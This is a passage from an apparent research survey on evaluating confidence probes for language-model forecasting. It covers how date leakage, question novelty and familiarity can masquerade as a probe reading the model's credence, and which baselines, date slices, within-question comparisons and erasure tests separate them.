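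News articles in the prompt can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, because the search engine ranked old pages using data from after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead searching a fixed archive with reliable dates, using a simple method that contains no later knowledge.

Some questions that resolve after the cutoff also opened long before it. Paleka and colleagues mention a market on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad where people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model may have read a crowd's probability for such a question during training. Researchers should record when each question opened, because a model is more familiar with these questions than one would expect from their resolution dates.

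### Short date slices

A question's resolution date can predict how well a model does even when every question resolves after the model's cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and measured how much each model's Brier score improved on a human crowd's. Four of the five did better on the earlier half of these questions than on the later half, by as much as 0.061. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to legitimate knowledge, which is most useful for events soon after the cutoff. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish this effect from memorised answers. A drop in a probe's score at the cutoff could likewise reflect either cause.

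The remedy is to sort questions by resolution date into slices of a month or less and compare answers only within a slice. This costs much less than it seems to. Suppose a set has 1,200 questions, half of which the model gets right. For a probe with no ability, the standard error of the AUROC, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

where *n* is the number of right answers and *m* the number of wrong ones. With all 1,200 questions together, this is 0.0167. Dividing them into twelve equal slices leaves only a twelfth of the right-wrong pairs, but the average of the twelve AUROCs has a standard error of 0.0168. Even with 120 slices of ten questions, it is only 0.0175. The real cost comes from slices where the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because they contain no pairs to compare.

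Zhang and Stadie use the common rule that a test can reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 questions, half of them answered correctly, a researcher could reliably distinguish an AUROC of 0.66 from chance, but not one of 0.60. With 400 questions, the smallest detectable AUROC is about 0.58.

These figures assume that questions are independent, but forecasting questions often are not. A single election can decide dozens of them. If 1,200 questions come in groups of five and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, an average score is only as precise as one from 1,200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 400 independent questions. The problem is worse in short time slices, since one event can dominate a week's questions. Taking one or two questions per event is better than taking many.

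### Matching the slices

A researcher will often train a probe on some slices and test it on others, or compare its performance before and after the cutoff. The slices then need similar questions. The main features to match are these:

- **Subject.** Sources differ greatly. About half of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, came from one database of armed conflicts, according to its developers' figures, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce.
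- **Wording and length.** If people wrote the older questions and a program wrote the newer ones, style reveals the period. Taking every slice from the same source avoids this.
- **Horizon**, the time between the date of the forecast and the date the question resolves. Zhang and Stadie found an apparent drop of 0.048 in GPT-5.4's score at its cutoff, but it disappeared when they balanced the horizons on each side.
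- **Share of "yes" outcomes.** Without this, a probe that predicts events can gain from the date alone.

Difficulty can also change with time. In *FinCutBench*, four models' errors in forecasting company earnings roughly doubled for results published after their knowledge ended. But the errors of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that answered the same questions, also grew, and the additional increase in the four models' errors was not statistically significant. The later quarters were harder to forecast. An older model can therefore serve as a check on difficulty, as can a crowd forecast made before the question resolved.

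To match two slices on these features, a researcher can discard surplus questions cell by cell, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with prompts. If 60% of one slice resolved "yes" and 40% of the other did, this keeps 80% of the questions. With five unrelated features, each with two values and the same imbalance, there are 32 cells and matching keeps about 63%. In practice the figure will be lower, because the counts in small cells also differ by chance. Matching many slices at once discards even more questions, so it makes sense to balance the sources first and discard questions only to correct the remaining imbalance.

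### Filling the four cells

Matching slices controls for date but not for familiarity. Controlling for familiarity requires both easy and hard questions about familiar subjects, and both kinds about unfamiliar subjects. A question is easy if a sensible forecaster would be nearly certain of the outcome, and hard if the outcome is close to a coin toss.

Share prices can fill all four cells with one form of words. The prices in this example are made up.

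| Company | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It closed last month at $400. Will it close this month above $800? | It closed last month at $400. Will it close this month above $400? |
| A small company first listed after the cutoff | It closed last month at $12. Will it close this month above $24? | It closed last month at $12. Will it close this month above $12? |

Whether a question is easy or hard depends on its numbers, so a probe can't detect the difference from a particular word. All the questions have the same subject, length and horizon. Changing "above" to "below" in half of the easy questions balances the "yes" and "no" outcomes. The prompt has to include last month's price because it isn't in the model's training data.

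The facts that Qian and colleagues discarded could supply many more easy questions. A figure that barely changes from month to month is a poor test of a model's memory, but a model that has last month's value should be nearly certain that the next one will fall within a wide range.

Researchers should measure familiarity without using the probe. They could use the subject's page views from before the cutoff, or test whether the model can answer simple questions about the subject. Page views from after the event are unsuitable because the event itself may have made the subject famous. A question could count as easy if the crowd forecast is below 5% or above 95%, and as hard if it is between 40% and 60%. Researchers should then ask the model for its own probability and drop easy questions on which it is unsure. With small models, this may remove many of the easy questions.

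Unfamiliar easy questions and familiar hard ones are rare. The earlier made-up set of 1,000 had only 100 of each. Getting 200 questions in every cell from such a source would take 2,000 questions and leave 1,200 unused. Writing questions for the rare cells takes less work, but the same template must then appear in all four cells, or the probe could distinguish the cells by question style.

Easy cells also contain few mistakes. If the model gets 95% of 200 questions right, only ten answers are wrong, and the AUROC within that cell has a standard error of about 0.09. Comparing the probe's outputs between cells is more informative, especially for unfamiliar easy questions against familiar hard ones.

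Questions about share prices alone would make a weak test, even if there were many of them. Share prices tend to rise and fall together, so 200 hard questions from the same month may largely reflect one movement of the market. A probe that works on share prices may also fail on elections or court rulings. Spreading the four cells over several subjects and months addresses both problems but leaves fewer questions for each subject and month.

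## Baselines and comparisons that expose a novelty detector

Even on well-chosen questions, a confidence probe's AUROC means little by itself, because a simpler predictor with no access to the model's credence might score just as well. A researcher can build several such predictors and check whether the probe beats each one, then all of them combined. Each comparison rules out one way of scoring well but can also mislead.

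### Predicting from the date

The simplest baseline is a logistic regression that uses only dates to predict whether the model's answer is right. Its inputs are the month in which the question resolves, the number of days from forecast to resolution, and any year the question mentions. It should treat each month as a separate category, because accuracy may drop suddenly at the model's training cutoff. A probe that can't beat this baseline may have learned only which periods the model does well on.

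In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) warns that a correctness probe can be "in effect a cutoff classifier". Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which correctly answered 140 of the 296 pre-cutoff questions and 95 of the 488 post-cutoff ones. A predictor that uses only which side of the cutoff a question falls on has an AUROC of 0.66 on this set, by the earlier two-group formula. The cutoff labels are imperfect, because 107 of the post-cutoff questions have answers that were already true before the stated cutoff, according to the dates in Kazei's data.

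A date-only predictor can be too weak a baseline if the effect of date differs by subject. On science questions, Qwen3-1.7B did better after the cutoff (42%) than before it (29%), apparently because it had learned about OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in later training. A regression with one date effect for all subjects would miss this, and a probe could beat that regression just by combining date with subject.

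If the probe performs only as well as a predictor that uses just the event's date, it could still be reading the model's probability, because a sensible model may also be less sure about later events.

### Predicting from the question's text

A text-only classifier is trained on the same correctness labels as the probe, but without the model's activations. It can detect dates, subjects, question formats and differences in writing style.

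Kazei compared the probe with four classifiers of this kind. The first uses the words in the question, and the second uses simple measurements such as its length and any year it mentions. The third adds the question's subject, and the fourth also adds a label for whether the question is well known, obscure or post-cutoff. The table gives the share of questions that each method classified correctly.

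| Prediction | Always guessing the commoner label | Best classifier without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer right? All questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Is the answer right? Pre-cutoff questions | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Is the answer right? Obscure pre-cutoff questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Is the question post-cutoff? | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |

On pre-cutoff questions, the probe beats guessing by 32 percentage points but beats the best classifier that doesn't use activations by only 3. That 3-point lead is within the variation between test splits. It is also slightly inflated, because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four classifiers for the baseline.

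On two standard trivia sets, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. A lead over a text classifier does not rule out familiarity, because the classifier lacks information, present in the activations, about which people and places the model has read about.

A text classifier trained on data that includes the events may have learned the answers, so its training data should predate the questions. A strong classifier may also make real forecasts, for instance by learning that share prices rarely double in a month. A good credence would reflect the same fact, so a tie between the probe and a strong classifier is again ambiguous.

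### The parallel with membership inference

Researchers who study membership inference have already run into this problem. They try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. To test a method, they need texts that were in the data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). They often take the members from before the training cutoff and the non-members from after it.

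Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with classifiers that never looked at a model, and these blind classifiers beat the best published method on all eight. One dataset, WikiMIA, has members from before 2017 and non-members from after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best published method identified 43% of the members. Checking whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52%, and a classifier that saw only which words each text contained identified 95%. A weak baseline such as the date check can therefore greatly understate how well members and non-members can be separated without a model.

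Removing the obvious dates did not solve the problem. Another dataset used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the members to its website earlier than the non-members and had changed its file format in between. Traces such as links ending in ".htm" instead of ".html" helped a blind classifier identify 55% of members with 1% false alarms, compared with 19% for the best published method. A forecasting set could have a similar flaw if its question template changed partway through.

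A confidence probe is like a membership inference method, with right and wrong answers in place of members and non-members. Both get credit for differences that are visible without access to the model. In a fair membership test, a blind classifier, which has no such access, should do no better than chance, so any success shows that the dataset is flawed. But in forecasting, a question's text can legitimately predict whether a model will be right, since some questions are easy. The probe therefore has to beat the text classifier's score, but a text classifier score above 0.5 is no reason to discard the questions.

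### Predicting from familiarity

The usual measure of a model's familiarity with a text is average surprise, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token before reading it. If a three-token name gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its average surprise is (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.30. An unfamiliar name usually scores higher than a famous one. The familiarity baseline predicts correctness from average surprise alone, so a probe that beats it must use information that average surprise doesn't capture.

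Surprise at a whole question is a poor measure of familiarity, because it also depends on wording and length and may partly reflect the model's credence. A question about whether Microsoft's shares will double this month may score high partly because such a rise is improbable. Measuring surprise only on the subject's name, placed in a fixed neutral sentence, avoids most of these problems. Page views from before the cutoff are a useful second measure of familiarity, since the model's probabilities can't affect them.

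Familiarity can also predict failure instead of success. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe that reads a maths problem's difficulty could predict if a model's right answer would survive changes to the problem, such as rewording or an added contradictory premise. It used average surprise as a baseline. On problems from MATH, a widely used benchmark, ranking the more familiar problems as safer gave an AUROC of 0.68. On competition problems, the same ranking gave 0.36, which is worse than guessing, and the opposite ranking would have given 0.64. The difficulty probe reversed as well, from 0.88 on MATH to 0.35 on competition problems.

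The familiarity baseline was informative on the competition problems, but a researcher who assumed that familiar means safe would have dismissed it. Researchers should therefore fit the baseline's direction on training questions that resemble the test questions.

The comparison between the probe and familiarity is weak evidence. On the hidden test cases for small models, the difficulty probe was right on 10 of 14 and familiarity on 8 or 9. The AUROC of 0.88 comes from 34 labeled cases, and Ishraq and colleagues had used the same cases to decide which direction the probe should point.

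### A probe trained to detect novelty

Average surprise measures familiarity with one number, whereas a confidence probe can use thousands. A fairer baseline is a second probe trained to predict novelty, using the same layer, token position and number of training questions. Its label can be whether a question is post-cutoff or whether the model knows the question's subject. A logistic regression with a single input then converts the novelty probe's output into a probability that the model's answer is right. If the novelty probe predicts right answers as well as the confidence probe does, we need not suppose that the confidence probe reads anything else.

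A novelty probe may also detect the model's confidence. In an ordinary training set, the model is usually more confident about old questions than new ones, so a probe trained to separate old from new can learn to detect confidence instead. It would then score similarly to the confidence probe because both detect the same thing. Training the novelty probe on equal numbers of easy and hard questions, for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, largely prevents this.

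A novelty probe might detect dates and wording instead of what the model has seen. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) handles the same problem for models that work on tables. It replaces the model under test with one trained on entirely different data, keeps the datasets and labels unchanged, and counts only the original model's excess accuracy as a real signal. For a novelty probe, the replacement could be a newer model that has read about all the events. If a probe on the newer model is just as good at separating the events the original model had seen from those it hadn't, dates or wording are enough to explain the separation.

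### Adding the confidence probe to the baselines

A confidence probe could lose to one of these rivals and still contain information that none of them has. To check, a researcher fits two logistic regressions, one on the rivals' scores alone and one that adds the confidence probe's score:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·date + b₂·text + b₃·familiarity + b₄·novelty + b₅·confidence

The regression measures how much the last term improves predictions on held-out questions. Each classifier's scores in it must come from questions that classifier was not trained on. Otherwise, the classifier that overfits most will look most useful.

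*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a confidence probe with a text-based classifier on step-by-step reasoning. The classifier used eleven features of the visible text, such as how often the model checks its work, and had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78 for predicting right answers. The probe reached 0.81, and adding its score to the text features improved the classifier's predictions.

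A gain of this kind can come from familiarity if the familiarity baseline is imprecise. In the earlier made-up set of 1,000 post-cutoff questions, the model gets 55% right on familiar subjects and 25% on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that page views classify 80% of the subjects in each group correctly, and that the probe measures familiarity perfectly and nothing else. Page views then have an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.66. Adding the probe to page views raises the AUROC by 0.06, even though the probe doesn't measure credence at all. Including several different measures of familiarity in the baseline reduces this error.

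The measured gain over a baseline also depends on the metric. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, predicted whether AI agents would fail at tasks they had attempted several times. A predictor that used only the results of the other attempts at a task had an AUROC of 0.894. Adding a record of the current attempt raised this to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103. The ranking improved, but the probabilities were no more accurate by the Brier score, so researchers who want to use a probe's output as a probability should report both metrics.

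### Comparing questions from the same period

Rather than modelling the effect of date, a within-period comparison removes most of it. Only right and wrong answers from the same slice of dates count as pairs, and the score is the share of these pairs that the probe ranks correctly. The ordinary AUROC mixes such pairs with pairs from different periods:

AUROC = w · (within-period AUROC) + (1 − w) · (between-period AUROC)

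where *w* is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same period. In the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.71, *w* is 0.42, the within-period AUROC is 0.5 and the between-period AUROC is 0.86. With twelve similar monthly slices, *w* is only about 0.08, so an ordinary AUROC consists almost entirely of comparisons between months.

Text can contain clues to its date even when all the samples come from a short period. Das and colleagues examined a membership dataset that compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label used for submissions to a particular conference. Guessing membership from word choice alone worked slightly better than the best published method, although both identified under 3% of members at a 1% false alarm rate. Forecasting questions from a single month could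 contain similar clues to the week each one came from.

Within-period scoring doesn't control for familiarity. If there are enough questions, it helps to divide each month into bands of familiarity and count only pairs from the same band.

### Comparing answers to the same question

When a model answers the same question several times, some answers may be right and others wrong. The answers all share the question's date, subject, wording and difficulty. A probe that reads only these properties gives every answer the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

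Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference between overall and within-task AUROC with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 attempts and 0.5 within each task. On a set of about 80,000 attempts, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks. Linear probes on two open models' activations, read during the first ten turns, averaged 0.51 within tasks. A baseline that used only the length of the attempt so far beat the best probe overall, but also scored about 0.50 within tasks.

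Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same contrast in maths. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. A probe on the first four tokens of reasoning had an ordinary AUROC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers to compare. A probe trained to find differences between attempts at the same problem did slightly better from the 32nd token on, reaching 0.556 at most. A high ordinary AUROC is therefore no evidence that activations carry information about a particular attempt, though these results don't rule out that they do.

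For forecasting, this comparison can only test probes that read activations after the model has begun to answer. A probe at the end of the prompt would score 0.5 even if it read the model's credence perfectly, because all answers to a question share the same activations at that point.

The two explanations predict different results for probes that score a model's sampled answers. Suppose the model's credence in an event is 0.7, and it answers "yes" in some samples and "no" in others. A probe that reads credence should give the "yes" answers 0.7 and the "no" answers 0.3. This ranks the answers correctly when the event happens, which should be on 70% of such questions if the model is calibrated. The probe's average within-question AUROC would then be 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a novelty detector.

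A probe could also beat 0.5 by learning that "no" is right more often. If 60% of the questions resolve "no", a probe that always prefers "no" scores 0.6. Balancing the "yes" and "no" outcomes removes this advantage. The comparison drops every question on which all the sampled answers agree, and these may be the ones where the model is most confident.

Bulut describes another problem, which arises when researchers score an answer by the success rate of the other answers to the same question, as they often do to avoid using the answer's own result. If three of four answers are right, each right answer gets 2/3 and the wrong one gets 3/3. Within a question, this baseline ranks every wrong answer above every right one, so its AUROC is 0, whereas the correct reference for a probe is 0.5.

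### A worked case from logic puzzles

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied most of these tests to one probe. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it short logic puzzles and read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by then. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right. The main rival explanation here is difficulty rather than novelty.

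| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599 puzzles of mixed depth | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| 1,164 deeper puzzles | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| 1,164 deeper puzzles | Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

The probe clearly outperforms a baseline that uses only token confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The baseline does about as well as the probe once it also includes the question features, which are six simple facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof.

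Adding the probe to the full baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The interval is wide because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong. The result also depended on how the software split the questions for training. The interval was entirely above zero in 16 of 31 random variations.

In the two rows that use token confidence alone, the combined score equals the probe's score because of an error. Kirin had compressed the activations and the baseline features together, and the handful of features kept almost no weight among 24,576 activation values. Kirin fixed this by compressing only the activations. When measuring the gain over a baseline, it is worth checking for this error, since it can remove the baseline's effect without any visible sign.

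The within-question test gave the best evidence for the probe. Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from 43 puzzles (95% interval 64% to 83%). Puzzle difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

The signal still might not be confidence. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer was the one that stated its conclusion first. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Kirin suggests that the model may be settling on a wrong answer too early. On the 73 pairs, a simple word-based classifier given the same 48 tokens was right 75% of the time, as good as the probe, so the activations may add little information beyond the text itself.

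The choice of text classifier made a large difference. On the 599 puzzles, the word-based classifier reached an AUROC of 0.641. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model reached 0.770, slightly above the probe, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 0.552. If Kirin had tried only the Qwen model, the probe would have seemed far better than any text classifier.

The positive results come from one small model and one type of puzzle. The probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly on another version of the model and 53% of 253 pairs on school maths problems. The intervals for both figures include 50%, which is chance.

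### Erasing novelty from the probe's input

Another test removes the novelty signal from the activations and retrains the confidence probe on what is left. The model's own computation does not change. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can separate two groups if and only if their average activation vectors are identical. The simplest way to make them identical is to take the difference between the averages, scale it to length 1, and subtract each activation's component along this direction *d*:

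h′ = h − (d · h) d

Erasing the differences between twelve months takes up to eleven directions.

If the retrained probe scores as well as before, it does not need a linear novelty signal. If its score drops sharply, that would not prove it was a novelty detector, because making the averages identical removes every average difference between the two groups, including any difference in credence.

The earlier set of 1,000 questions shows the size of this effect. The model was nearly certain on 400 of the 500 familiar questions and 100 of the 500 unfamiliar ones. As before, x = f·u + c·v + noise, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, but c is now 1 when the model is nearly certain and −1 when it treats the question as a coin toss. The average of c is 0.6 for familiar questions and −0.6 for unfamiliar ones, so the average activations differ by 2u + 1.2v. Erasing that direction removes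 part of v. Apart from noise, the remainder is proportional to c − 0.6f.

| Questions | Number | Credence signal before | What remains after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, nearly certain | 400 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Familiar, coin toss | 100 | −1 | −1.6 |
| Unfamiliar, nearly certain | 100 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Unfamiliar, coin toss | 400 | −1 | −0.4 |

On the 800 questions where familiarity and certainty go together, the gap between certain and uncertain questions falls from 2 to 0.8. Relative to the noise, it falls by about two thirds. A probe that reads only credence would therefore lose much of its AUROC, and a researcher could wrongly call it a novelty detector.

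The table also shows that some trace of familiarity remains, because among the nearly certain questions, the unfamiliar ones now have the higher value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found such traces in the embeddings of large pretrained models. After erasure with *LEACE*, a probe could no longer detect the erased attribute in the usual check, but the attribute was still readable among items with the same label, with an AUROC of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.86 to 0.90 on another. After erasing novelty, a researcher should therefore test whether it is still readable among right answers alone and among wrong answers alone.

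A more selective form of erasure doesn't solve the problem for a probe retrained without a penalty on large weights. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) developed a method that removes a concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a chosen target, such as correctness. But they also proved that a linear classifier retrained without such a penalty makes the same predictions after any erasure that removes the same directions. The method can make a difference only if the probe keeps its old weights or is retrained with the penalty.

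A better remedy is to choose different questions for finding the direction. If the questions about familiar subjects and those about unfamiliar subjects each include equal numbers of easy and hard ones, the average of *c* is the same in both groups, and their average activations differ by 2u. Erasing this direction leaves *v* intact. This works only if the model is more certain about the questions labeled easy, and by the same amount for both kinds of subject.

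### How many questions a slice needs

Suppose a monthly slice has 150 questions, of which the model gets 60 right and 90 wrong, and the probe's AUROC is 0.60. The AUROC of a probe with no ability would have a standard error of √(151 / (12 × 60 × 90)), or 0.048, by the formula given earlier. The observed score is 2.1 standard errors above 0.5, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. If the probe's true AUROC is 0.60, a slice of this size will pass the threshold only slightly more than half the time.

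Looking at many slices separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With twelve slices of this size, a probe with no ability would reach 0.60 on at least one about a fifth of the time. The average across the twelve is much more reliable. Its standard error is 0.014, so an average of 0.60 would be about seven standard errors above chance.

Within-question tests need their own calculation, because the number of pairs depends on how evenly the answers divide. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the standard error for a probe with no ability as

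√(Σ nm(n + m + 1) / 12) / Σ nm

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of right and wrong answers to each question, and the sums run over all questions. With 100 questions and ten answers to each, the standard error is 0.019 if every question has five right and five wrong answers. If every question has nine right and one wrong, it is 0.032. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, a researcher could reliably detect an AUROC of 0.55 in the first case and 0.59 in the second.

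Showing that a probe beats the baselines takes more data than showing that it beats chance. If the probe's score and the baseline's score correlate at 0.5 across repeated samples, the difference between them also has a standard error of about 0.048 in a slice of 150 questions. Reliably detecting a true lead of 0.04 would take about twelve such slices, or 1,800 questions, and more if several questions depend on the same event.

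## What published forecasting probes show when read with these tests in mind

Few researchers have trained confidence probes on questions about future events, and none appears to have compared such a probe with a predictor that uses only novelty. Kazei made a similar comparison, but on factual questions. Sarfati and colleagues report the most detailed forecasting results, with enough information about their questions and experiments to estimate how much of those results novelty could explain.

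### The forecaster and its probes

Their main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the developer Eternis made by training Qwen3-8B to forecast with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model when its answers turn out well. The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak and colleagues created by having language models write questions from news reports. A typical prompt has a question, a little background and passages from five earlier news articles. The model reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right.

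A prompt and its reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and the probe has to turn all their activations into one input of fixed size. Sarfati and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- **Mean pooling** averages the vectors of all the tokens.
- **Attention pooling** takes a weighted average. The weight of a token with activation *h* is proportional to exp(q · h), where *q* is a vector learned in training, so the probe can concentrate on a few tokens.
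- **Covariance pooling** compresses each token's vector into two lists of 64 numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and averages the 4,096 products over the tokens. This can pick up features that tend to occur together.

They trained a probe of each kind at each of seven points, from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, in all 36 layers, for 756 probes in total. Each probe learned from one answer to each training question. The test set had 302 other questions with ten answers each.

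Attention probes ranked the answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them equally well and were better calibrated. The best one read layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues picked it from a grid of scores on the test questions, so its results are probably slightly too good. This probe also uses products that are not linear in the activations, so it might still read novelty after erasure with LEACE.

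### Equal ranking, better calibration

The chosen probe ranked answers about as well as the model's stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Its calibration was much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. Answers the model rated around 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those it rated around 0.75 were right only 44% of the time.

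Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". This assumes that the probe reads an accurate estimate the model already has. But the probe was trained on tens of thousands of answers marked right or wrong, which is enough to correct a bad estimate. If the activations contained only the number the model was about to state, a probe trained on those labels would learn to turn 0.93 into 0.70, which would leave the ranking unchanged and lower the calibration error. The made-up probe that read only the period of each question had a calibration error of 0 for the same reason.

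A fairer comparison would use the same labels to correct the stated probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on competition maths, using isotonic regression, which replaces stated probabilities with observed success rates without reversing their order. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state accurate confidence, the corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. In forecasting, the probe and the stated probabilities already ranked equally well, so the same correction might remove most of the probe's advantage.

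The probe's calibration also got worse on other sets of questions. Its error was 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, although the stated probabilities did worse on both (0.089 and 0.178). On the Al Jazeera questions, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.587. The study reports no AUROC for the probe on those questions, so we can't tell whether its scores still separated right answers from wrong ones, even though its calibration error was lower.

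Al Jazeera's style is unlikely to fully explain the rise to 0.140, because Chandak and colleagues list Al Jazeera among the five outlets behind the main test set. Date may matter more. There are two Al Jazeera sets, one from late 2025 and one from the first quarter of 2026, and the prompts in the later set contain no news articles. Sarfati and colleagues don't specify which set the 0.140 comes from. A probe would go wrong if it had learned the model's usual success rate on unfamiliar questions and that rate changed, or if it had learned to correct the model's credence and the model became more overconfident.

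### Two models without forecasting training

The probe might work only because Eternis trained the model to forecast. To check this, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using 11,835 answers to 3,945 OpenForesight questions. They tested the probes on 2,960 answers. The prompts contained more relevant articles than those in the original dataset.

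| Model | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC | Probe ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes ranked the GLM models' answers better than the models' stated confidence did. Some of this lead could come from the written reasoning, which the probes read up to the final answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in that reasoning. On 423 answers without such a draft, the probe led by 0.055 in AUROC (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). GLM-4.5-Air sometimes stated a probability partway through its reasoning. On the 1,747 answers where it did not, the probe led by 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149).

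At least for GLM-4.5-Air, then, the activations contain useful information that the stated probability lacks. That information could be a better estimate that the model doesn't report, or it could be familiarity, if the model doesn't lower its stated probability enough on unfamiliar subjects.

The controls can't establish whether the probes read a probability or only unfamiliarity. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored near chance, so the training procedure doesn't find a signal in just any labels. But shuffling also breaks the link between familiarity and right answers, so a probe that detects only unfamiliarity would score near chance too. Sarfati and colleagues also checked that reasoning length doesn't explain the GLM-4.5-Air result. They report no predictor based on dates, question text or familiarity.

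### The dates of the questions

Qwen3 has no official training cutoff. When Chandak and colleagues asked the models for one, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024, and the models usually treated 2024 events as future events. The 302 test questions resolve between May and August 2025, after the release of Qwen3's weights in April 2025, so its training data can't include the outcomes.

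Eternis-Forecaster is newer than Qwen3, and its release date doesn't rule out that it saw the answers in training. According to Sarfati and colleagues, its forecasting training used the OpenForesight training questions, which stop in April 2025. If Eternis added no later data, the test questions also fall after the forecaster's training cutoff. The study gives no cutoffs for the GLM models. If their training data run past May 2025, they may have recalled some of the answers they got right, and their probes may partly detect that recall.

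The probe's training questions resolve between January 2024 and April 2025. If Qwen3's knowledge ends sometime in 2024, some of these questions resolve before its cutoff and some after, and a probe gains the most accuracy from reading the date when its training questions are mixed in this way. The gain may have been smaller here, because the forecaster had already trained on all of these questions before its answers were used to train the probe.

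Anyone building a novelty baseline from this dataset has reason to distrust the training dates, because news articles often report events late or mention old ones. For the test set, Chandak and colleagues had a model search for the earliest date on which each question could have been answered, and kept only the 64% of questions for which that date fell in the test period. They skipped this search for the training questions because of its cost, so some training questions labeled as events of early 2025 will be about earlier events.

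### How much novelty could explain

Probes that read the end of the prompt can only rank questions, and they already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues say the ranking improves while the model reasons, but the probe they chose, which reads the end of the reasoning, scored no higher. Nearly all of that probe's measured ability could therefore come from the question and the articles, including how novel they are.

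Date alone can't account for a score of 0.76. The test set has 94 questions that resolve in May, 85 in June, 76 in July and 47 in August, and Chandak and colleagues found that models' accuracy fell gradually from month to month. If, to use made-up rates, accuracy was 42% in May, 38% in June, 34% in July and 28% in August, a predictor that used only the month would have an AUROC of 0.56. A within-month comparison would confirm that date isn't enough. Even if each question counts only once, the within-month AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.035, so the test set is large enough to distinguish 0.60 from chance.

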